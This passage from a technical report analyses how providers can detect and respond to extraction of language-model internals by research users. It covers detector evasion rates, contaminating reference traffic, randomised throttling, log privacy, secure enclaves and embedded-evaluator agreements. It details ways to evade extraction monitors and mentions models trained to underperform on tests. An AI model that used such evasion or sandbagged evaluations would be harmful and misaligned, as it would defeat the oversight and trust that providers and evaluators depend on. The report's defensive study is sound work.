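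The observer sees only 010, 001 and 111. Anyone could work out from three bits which examples went into the mask, but with hundreds of bits and a little random noise in the mask, this amounts to solving a learning parity with noise (LPN) problem.

Canetti and Karchmer built such algorithms for noisy parities, for finding a function's strongest correlations with parities of a few bits, and for decision trees whose size is at most polynomial in the number of inputs. They note that these algorithms would get past any efficient monitor of extraction queries. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, turned this into a theorem about defences that analyse the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers before they can rebuild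 the model. If a strong version of the LPN assumption holds, no efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness is sound for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute.

This result does not apply directly to large language models. It rules out a general guarantee for a class of models, so a particular monitor may still catch particular attackers. The attacker also hides by sending uniformly random inputs, which works only where honest clients send something similar, and researchers' prompts are mostly readable text. Karchmer extended the method to some distributions in which each input feature varies independently, but only for functions that depend on very few features, and the words in a prompt are far from independent. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) lists reliance on unproven hardness assumptions among the framework's drawbacks.

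Some deep networks are also protected in theory. According to Ozer and Yun, the provable method for stealing a two-layer ReLU network does not extend to deeper ones, because a deep enough network can compute a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient attacker can distinguish from random. Some large networks therefore cannot be copied efficiently from their outputs, whether or not the attacker disguises the queries. But language models are not trained to behave like random functions, and the argument assumes that the attacker sees only the final output. If an endpoint returns the activations between layers, an attacker can treat each layer as a separate, shallow problem, so this protection probably would not apply.

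### What imitation costs

An attacker can hide extraction queries among honest-looking ones, but this makes the attack longer. In an early test on decision trees, *Fraternal Twins* (2017) used an attacker who sent 40 random cover queries for every extraction query. That disguise was crude, and others may not need so many extra queries, since Karchmer's theorem also covers small decision trees.

Pal and colleagues tested whether VarDetect, their detector for image classifiers, could catch attackers who hide extraction queries among ordinary ones. It missed an attack on a clothing classifier when 5% of the attacker's queries were for extraction. At 15%, it caught every type of attack on all three classifiers tested, except one that it caught at 25%. To stay hidden, an attacker who needs 100,000 extraction queries would therefore have to send more than 667,000 queries in most cases, and more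 than 400,000 in the exception.

They also gave the attacker full knowledge of VarDetect's autoencoder and tried to alter individual pictures so that the autoencoder would place them among the honest ones. This failed at every step size they tried. They tested only one standard method, on pictures of handwritten digits, so a stronger attack might still work. Zhang, Chen and Wagner tested their SEAT detector on image classifiers and found that it raised the cost of extraction by 3.8 to 16 times even for attackers who had adapted to it.

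On text, the disguised prompts that Liu and colleagues tried made the most diluted attack harder to detect but also produced a worse copy. A second way of choosing such prompts was no better for the attacker. It lowered detection at a 5% share only from 84% to 78%, and the copy lost as much accuracy as with the first.

Khilar measured the trade-off in the most detail, by training a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on what each simulated campaign would have collected. Before training, the model answered 3.5% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly. The table shows how many percentage points it gained from each campaign's data and how often hollowed selection, Khilar's most robust detector, caught that campaign.

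| Campaign | Points gained from 3,000 queries | Share of the undisguised gain | Weeks in which hollowed selection caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics dataset, no disguise | 10.4 | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with real users' prompts as half the queries | 7.6 | 73% | 50% to 96% |
| Mathematics problems written to resemble users' prompts | 4.4 | 42% | Evaded every detector |
| Real users' prompts, with more mathematics than usual | 2.2 | 21% | 4% or less |

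Padding completely defeated the two-scale test on the 17 weeks that Khilar kept for the final evaluation. It works less well against hollowed selection, because it shortens an account's fingerprint, say from (0, 2) to (0, 1), without changing its direction. The detection rate was 50% to 57% in windows of up to 252 accounts, 89% with a different sentence encoder, and 96% when the monitor covered every account active that week.

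Every campaign that evaded all the detectors kept at most 42% of the gain, because it had too few prompts that were both useful and ordinary. When a language model rewrote mathematics problems in the style of real users, only 7.9% of the results passed as genuine, and the final selection was equivalent to about 151 distinct prompts. A company that forwards its own customers' requests would not face this shortage.

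The undisguised campaign also did well, despite being the easiest to detect. By the end of its first week, when the first alarm came, it had sent enough queries for a gain of 8.8 points. The best covert campaign gained half as much from almost twice as many queries. In this experiment, an attacker who expected to lose the accounts after a week would have done better not to hide.

These figures come from one small model, one benchmark and two random seeds, and the training answers came from existing datasets instead of a live model. The covert campaigns gained between 4 and 18 extra correct answers out of 400. Disguising the prompts also didn't reduce the gains of models that already had the skill. Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small model, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts and nothing more from 900, apparently because it learned only the answer format. It learned just as well from disguised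 prompts.

Attackers can also choose which accounts the monitor flags. In another of Khilar's tests, 5 of the 50 colluding accounts sent the most distinctive queries. The two-scale test flagged those five and none of the other 45, so a provider that banned the flagged accounts would have left the rest running. Hollowed selection flagged 49% to 59% of those 45.

### Corrupting the reference traffic

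Detectors that learn what is normal from past traffic can learn to treat an attack as normal if it grows slowly. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew gradually over the weeks used to set the thresholds. Once it reached full size, hollowed selection caught it 32% of the time, compared with 98% for a campaign that began abruptly. The detection rate fell from 80% to 2% for the conformal version of the two-scale test, and from 89% to zero for a third detector, which checks several suspicious groups at once.

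A threshold with a 1% false positive rate is the 99th percentile of past scores, so once more than 1% of the past windows contain the attack, the attack's own scores set the threshold. This could happen quickly because a research programme has little history. With 99 past scores, the threshold is the highest of them, and one window containing the attack is enough to raise it.

Contamination can also hide a steady attack whose share of the queries matches the share of extraction prompts in the reference pool. When extraction prompts made up 5% of the pool in tests by Liu and colleagues, their detector caught only 0.3% of windows in which the attacker also had a 5% share. With 10% in both, it caught none. Those windows looked normal because their mixture matched the reference, while the detector flagged 94% of completely honest windows.

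Keeping an old copy of the reference traffic helps somewhat. On the weeks Khilar used for development, an attacker who started slowly cut the two-scale test's detection rate from 95% to 12%, and a reference frozen from early weeks raised it to 44%. The false positive rate was then 5.2%, against a target of 1%, because honest traffic had also changed. For internal-access endpoints, reference runs by the provider's own staff would be safer from this attack, since outside accounts don't contribute to them.

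### Does the cost survive at internal-access endpoints?

All the measured costs of imitation come from attackers who received labels, scores or text. For attackers who receive internals, the pessimistic argument goes like this:

1. Some honest projects send ordinary text and request the same internals as an extractor.
2. Ordinary text gives the extractor as much as specially chosen queries would.
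3. These projects are common enough that flagging them all would produce too many false alarms.
4. The provider has no evidence apart from the queries.

If all four were true, a careful attacker would be nearly impossible to catch. They are not equally convincing.

Some honest projects, such as transcoder studies, make the same queries as an extractor, but most research methods offer an attacker less cover. An attacker posing as a patching project would depart from the usual pattern by requesting full logits or both the inputs and outputs of a matrix. Blending in also gets harder as the attacker tries to copy more of the model. Copying one feed-forward block looks like an ordinary transcoder study, but copying a whole model would also require the inputs and outputs of the attention matrices in every layer, which far fewer honest projects would need.

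An attacker can solve for a linear map or the final matrix using ordinary text, but some other attacks need specially chosen vectors. The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary text is enough to copy a model's behaviour. Shafran et al. (2024), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, found that access to data like the victim model's training data mattered more to extraction than how the attacker chose queries. This suggests that an attacker with a good collection of ordinary text loses little by sending it unaltered. Khilar's results suggest otherwise for narrow skills, because ordinary chat contained too little mathematics to teach the skill to a model that lacked it.

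Where ordinary text is enough for the attack, imitating a researcher takes almost no extra effort. VarDetect might force an attacker to send 6.67 times as many queries. That would raise 100,000 queries to 667,000, but it would raise the five prompts that could in theory determine a matrix to only 34. The more realistic estimate of 64 prompts would become 427, which would not look unusual for a research project.

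The provider partly controls how common matching projects are. If it gave both sides of a matrix to 15 of 300 projects, the bound would limit detection to 20% at a 1% false positive rate. If it gave them to only one of the 300, the bound would no longer limit detection, and the provider could review every account that made such a request. No provider has published how often honest projects ask for these combinations. That frequency would depend on what the endpoint offers as well as on what researchers want.

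A research programme usually knows who its users are and what they said they would do, so the weakest claim is that the provider has only the queries.

### Evidence beyond the queries

Identity checks help most against stolen keys. They also make it harder to split an attack across accounts, because an attacker who wanted 50 accounts would have to recruit or invent 50 researchers, but solving for a matrix takes only one account.

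An approved plan limits which honest projects an attacker can imitate, but an attacker can propose a transcoder project from the start. The provider could then ask whether the applicant has done similar work and whether the project produced a transcoder. An attacker could train a real transcoder on the same data, so producing one is only weak evidence of honesty.

An attacker who imitates a researcher will find it hard to evade a running count of the independent input-output pairs each account has received. Mixing in honest requests doesn't help, because they never lower the count. Starting slowly doesn't help either, because the limit is based on the size of the matrix, not on past traffic. But the count avoids Khilar's bound and Karchmer's theorem only by restricting honest users, who both results assume can work freely.

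Adding random errors to everyone's replies would be a weaker way to limit what an unrecognised attacker learns, and honest users would receive the errors too. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues studied this for models that answer yes or no in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018). They found that the number of queries an attacker needs grows only by a logarithmic factor, as long as the model gives the wrong answer less than half the time.

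Randomised checks rely on the provider's own random choices, which the attacker can neither imitate nor contaminate. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. If the provider slowed the group in 6 weeks out of 12, there would be 924 possible schedules. If the movement of work matched the real schedule more closely than any of the others, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 924, however much honest traffic drifted.

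In simulations on chat traffic, this test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but it also flagged an honest team with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. Its twelve weekly blocks take a quarter of a year. The test would not expose a dishonest researcher with only one account, who has nowhere to move the work.

For a small research programme, reviewing projects at random may be more useful. If the provider reviewed a random 5% of projects each month, any given project would have a 46% chance of a review within a year, and an attacker could not lower that chance by imitating a researcher. The log of a perfect imitation would contain no evidence of extraction, so the review would have to go beyond it, for example by asking the researcher to explain particular requests and show the results.

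## What should follow an alarm, and what does logging cost researchers?

Most alarms at a research programme would concern honest projects. In the earlier example of 300 accounts and an attacker who is active for one week of the year, only about 1 flag in 174 was correct. A provider that suspended every flagged account would interrupt honest work about 173 times for each attacker it stopped.

A second, independent sign makes extraction much more likely. Suppose a flagged account has also made requests outside its approved plan, which 80% of attackers do in the week of an attack and 0.5% of honest accounts do in any given week. If the two signs are independent, the chance that the account is extracting the model rises from 0.6% to about 48%. The true figure would probably be lower, because an honest researcher who changes direction may well trigger both signs.

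### Matching the response to the evidence

The pairings below are suggestions based on the detectors' error rates, since no provider appears to have published a scheme for internal-access endpoints.

| Evidence | Response | Cost to an honest researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts unlike the reference traffic | A person reviews the log, and access continues | Someone reads their work |
| Requests outside the approved plan | A question to the project's leader | A reply, and perhaps an amended plan |
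| Volume far above the declared amount | Throttling to the declared rate | Slower work |
| A request that would expose a matrix | Hold the reply, or offer a coarser output | A delay, or less data |
| A familiar key used from a new place, on unfamiliar layers | Pause the key and phone its owner | A few hours |
| Several independent signs and no credible explanation | Suspension, with an appeal | The project |

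Khilar recommends human review of alarms before any action against accounts. In tests on chat traffic with 5,000 to about 7,500 account-weeks, between 54% and 73% of the accounts in flagged groups were colluders, so automatic action would have affected many honest users even when the alarm was right.

Review after the fact comes too late for attacks that need the fewest prompts. Someone who can solve for a matrix with 64 prompts will finish long before a detector fills a window of 1,500, and throttling won't stop them either. The provider can limit this loss only by checking the request before answering it, which works for a rule about matrices but not for a test that needs a batch of prompts. Once the researcher has the data, the provider has to rely on the contract, for example by demanding that the researcher delete them.

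Asking the key's owner whether they sent the requests takes little effort and settles most stolen-key cases. The provider should phone rather than email, since a thief who has the key may also control the owner's email account. Asking is less useful if the researcher is dishonest, because the question warns them and they probably have an answer ready.

Coarser outputs can mean rounded numbers, added noise, or two logits instead of 32,000. B4B, the defence for image encoders, automatically adds noise as a user's coverage grows. The provider should tell the researcher about any loss of precision, because hidden noise could end up in a published result. In the earlier patching example, a patched score of 2 meant the patch had restored 75% of the difference between the two prompts. If unannounced noise moved the score to 1, the researcher would report 50% and attribute it to the model.

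Suspension is the hardest response to get right because the company may have its own reasons to want an evaluator gone, and a detector with many false alarms would always give it a plausible excuse. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) calls for a legal safe harbour that protects auditors from account suspension and legal reprisal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established good practice. Such a safe harbour could still allow suspension for extraction, as long as someone outside the team under evaluation makes the decision.

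### Throttling as an experiment

Khilar's randomised throttling test looks for accounts that take over the work of a group the provider has slowed down.

1. The provider chooses a flagged group, a separate set of accounts to watch, and a series of weeks, all before slowing anyone down.
2. It draws a random schedule of weeks in which to slow the flagged group.
3. It compares the watched accounts' traffic on the suspicious subject in slowed and normal weeks, allowing for work that moves a week late.
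4. It repeats the calculation for every schedule it could have drawn. The p-value is the share of schedules that give a result at least as large as the real one.

In Khilar's simulations, a coin toss decided whether to slow the flagged group in each of twelve weeks. There were 4,094 possible schedules, excluding those that slowed the group always or never. Without a campaign, the test gave a false positive at the 1% level in one of 120 runs. It detected every campaign that moved its work to other accounts in runs where the flagged group held about half of the campaign's 50 accounts. Campaigns that dropped the work instead of moving it lost 40% of their throughput. In the largest population, the flagged group contained all 50 of the campaign's accounts, so the campaign had no other accounts to use and there was no movement for the test to detect.

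The honest team that set off the test in 82% to 98% of runs had 20 accounts that shared their work, and the provider had flagged half of them. The randomisation worked correctly in those runs, but it shows only that some accounts respond when the provider slows others. A research programme could reduce this problem because it knows which accounts belong to each project. It could treat work that moves within a project as weak evidence and ask for an explanation when work moves to a supposedly unrelated project.

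Each detection would slow many legitimate accounts, between 16 and 42 by Khilar's estimate. A twelve-week test would outlast some research visits. A six-week visit allows only 62 schedules, so the p-value could never fall below 1/62, or 1.6%. Daily periods would give more schedules, but an attacker could wait out a slow day.

Khilar also tried a gentler experiment in a simple simulation. Each reply included one of four equivalent suggestions for a follow-up question, chosen at random, and the provider checked whether accounts other than the one that received a suggestion asked that question. When a campaign took 10% of its later queries from these suggestions, the test caught it within four weeks 62% of the time. The test never caught a campaign that used a fixed list of prompts, and it flagged an honest team that shared answers just as often as the campaign that used the suggestions.

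### What a log reveals about the researcher

The log entries that help a provider detect extraction also describe unfinished research. Prompts reveal the test set, the layers and attention heads a researcher keeps returning to reveal the hypothesis, and the vectors they supply can reveal an unpublished method. The order of requests can also reveal a result. For example, a project that sends 2,000 varied prompts and then 300 variations on one of them has probably found a weakness there.

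Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators may need to keep their test data, methods and metrics from the company. A test loses its value if its questions enter the model's training data, which can happen by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Evaluators also have reason to limit who sees some test sets because they contain dangerous information, for example about cyberattacks.

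A company may be able to spoil a test just by knowing its method. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier judged by the share of true cases it catches. A company that knew this could make the classifier flag more of everything, raising both its score and the number of false alarms. The researchers compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised the official emissions test from details such as steering position and speed. An AI company would not need to recognise the test, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train a model to underperform on particular tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks.

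Logs from internal-access endpoints could make it easier for a company to train a model against an evaluator's test. If an evaluator found a steering vector that makes the model lie, the company could train the model until that vector has no effect, even though the model could still lie by another route. The test would then show an improvement that had not happened. This concern is based on incentives, and no case of a company using an evaluator's query log this way appears to be public.

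### The conflict of interest, and the case for logging

A company that reads its evaluator's queries learns about a damaging result before the evaluator has finished checking it. It could fix the model's behavior on the tested examples, prepare a rebuttal or refuse further access. Even if it does none of this, an evaluator who expects the company to read the queries may avoid awkward questions. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators have little bargaining power, because most evaluations are voluntary and the company can withdraw.

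Early knowledge can also help a company fix a weakness sooner. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. But an evaluator who reports a finding chooses when to disclose it and has a record of having done so, unlike one whose finding the company learns of from query logs.

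Bucknall and colleagues also explain why a company might want to monitor evaluators. It may want assurance that they are staying within the agreed limits, especially when those limits allow things its usual terms forbid, and that they are protecting what they have received. Seeing the evaluators' work can also help the company improve the evaluation. After an early audit by ARC, now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company could achieve much of this benefit by giving evaluators more information about the model, though evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the company already knew.

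Some providers offer "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of a customer's queries. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify the promise. For an endpoint that returns activations, keeping no record would prevent the provider from noticing an account that collects a matrix over several weeks. It would also deprive honest researchers of their best evidence that they did not request the data later found in a stolen copy.

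### Separating the log from the company

A provider can search a log for extraction without letting its staff read everything in it. To keep a running count of independent input-output pairs, it needs the layer, the position and a code that identifies the prompt, but not the prompt's wording. The provider could show its security staff these counts and seal the prompts and supplied vectors until an alarm justifies opening them. It should also seal the table of products from which it computes the count. Once a single vector has been recorded, the table reveals that vector except for its sign, and someone might be able to work out the prompt from it.

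Sealing the log restricts who can read it later. The provider's servers still have access to each prompt when it arrives, so the researcher has to trust that the company has not kept another copy.

**A third party holds the log.** Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. They expect companies to resist giving up control, and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. It would also be a new target for thieves, as Mercor, a supplier of training data, was when it was breached. To limit the damage from a theft, it could store prompts and settings but not returned activations, which the provider can recompute.

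**The provider could delay its review.** It could run automatic checks immediately but let nobody read the sealed entries until the researcher publishes or a fixed date passes. Once the researcher publishes, the hypotheses and weaknesses are public and only the unpublished test questions still need protection. A late review cannot stop someone who finished extracting the model months earlier, but the prospect of one may deter a researcher who could lose their career. After an alarm, the provider could open the log early if an outside reviewer agreed.

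**A secure enclave hides the queries.** It is a protected area of a chip that encrypts its memory so the machine's operator cannot read what runs inside. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it runs, which lets each side check the software before sending in anything secret. The company can then supply the model, and the evaluator can supply the test questions, without either seeing the other's contribution.

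Beers and Toner describe a trial of this idea by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions. Anthropic could not see the questions, but it did see the code that fed them to the model. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a test in which both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark inside an enclave on one NVIDIA H100 chip. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts.

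Each side can also hide parts of its code, but the enclave lets those parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out, such as ordinary arithmetic. Both sides must approve the code before it runs.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that enclave users still have to trust the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not to work together against them. Part of the chip's software is also closed to inspection. In the pilot, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators' protection against Google depended heavily on the chip makers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) said it was unclear how well current enclaves resist determined attackers, and estimated that secure evaluations of this type were one to four years away.

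Enclaves fit fixed tests better than exploratory research. A benchmark runs the same code on every question, while an interpretability researcher may rewrite the analysis ten times a day and would need approval for each version. An enclave would also hide extraction from the provider, so the detector would have to run inside it and report only its result.

A limit on the size of the results would help more. Someone can solve for a matrix using only approved arithmetic, but they still have to get the answer out of the enclave. The final matrix in the earlier example has 131 million entries and takes up about 262 megabytes at 16-bit precision. With a limit of one megabyte, less than 0.4% of it could leave at that precision. Many patching studies need only a few kilobytes of results.

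### What the 2026 programmes say

The programmes announced in 2026 describe access, premises and publication in some detail, but the assessors' own statements say little about query logs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one used only internally, and will read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and supplies their devices and infrastructure. The announcement does not mention whether OpenAI records the assessors' queries, who may read the records or how long it keeps them. OpenAI could presumably record everything the assessors do on its equipment.

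Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It can state publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives do not resolve. That committee could plausibly also hear a dispute over an extraction alarm.

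Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months and had the right to explain its conditions and limits publicly. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

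These terms also let OpenAI learn about some of the assessors' conversations. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches the team without prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

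Goodfire's work is the most relevant to extraction, because its interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models on their own platform. Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's ability to see Goodfire's queries therefore creates less conflict than it would for an assessor whose main task is to inform the public.

METR has worked under several sets of terms. In an August report on an incident involving OpenAI's agents, METR (2026) said it could describe the scope and terms of its work and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Companies can usually monitor what employees do on internal systems, so employee-like access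 may well bring the same monitoring unless the agreement excludes it.

Policy proposals leave the same gap. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating disputes. The seven design questions in its summary include information gathering, disclosure and terms of engagement, but not query logs. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming and auditors free from commercial influence. A rule barring the teams that train the model from reading an assessor's queries would serve both aims.

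### When an alarm reveals another team's work

A researcher's queries can also leak to other researchers, even if nobody at the company reads the log. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this kind of leak with a detector for attempts to fool an image classifier. The detector stored a fingerprint of every user's pictures in one shared history and rejected any new picture that closely resembled an old one. Anyone could find out whether another user had sent a certain picture by sending it and seeing whether the service rejected it.

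Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 pictures that simulated users had sent and 1,000 that nobody had sent. The attack classified all 2,000 correctly. They argue, without testing it, that extraction detectors would leak in the same way if they used a log shared by all users. At the time, the published extraction detectors they considered judged each user separately.

Khilar's more recent monitor pools accounts, which Khilar acknowledges can open side channels. The monitor probably leaks less than the picture detector, since a weekly alarm about a group reveals much less than an instant refusal of one query. But a rule that refuses near-identical prompts across all accounts would leak in the same way the picture detector did.

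Rival research teams have good reasons to exploit such a leak. One team might suspect that another has found a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. If the first team sent a close variant and the provider refused it as a near-duplicate, the refusal would confirm the suspicion before the other team had published anything or told the company.

Counting input-output pairs across all accounts could reveal what a project is about. Suppose the provider refuses further requests for a matrix once all accounts together have received 4,096 pairs. If a team is refused after collecting 1,100 pairs, it knows that others have collected about 3,000. By repeating this for each layer, the team could learn which layers its rivals are studying, and it would also use up the shared allowance.

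The provider can avoid most of this by basing automatic refusals only on an account's own history and sending pooled alarms to a human reviewer. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a defence limited to single users cannot stop an attacker who opens many accounts, but this is less of a problem for a research programme that checks identities. With a limit of 400 pairs per account, an attacker would need 11 approved accounts to reach 4,096 pairs, and the reviewer would still see the pooled total.
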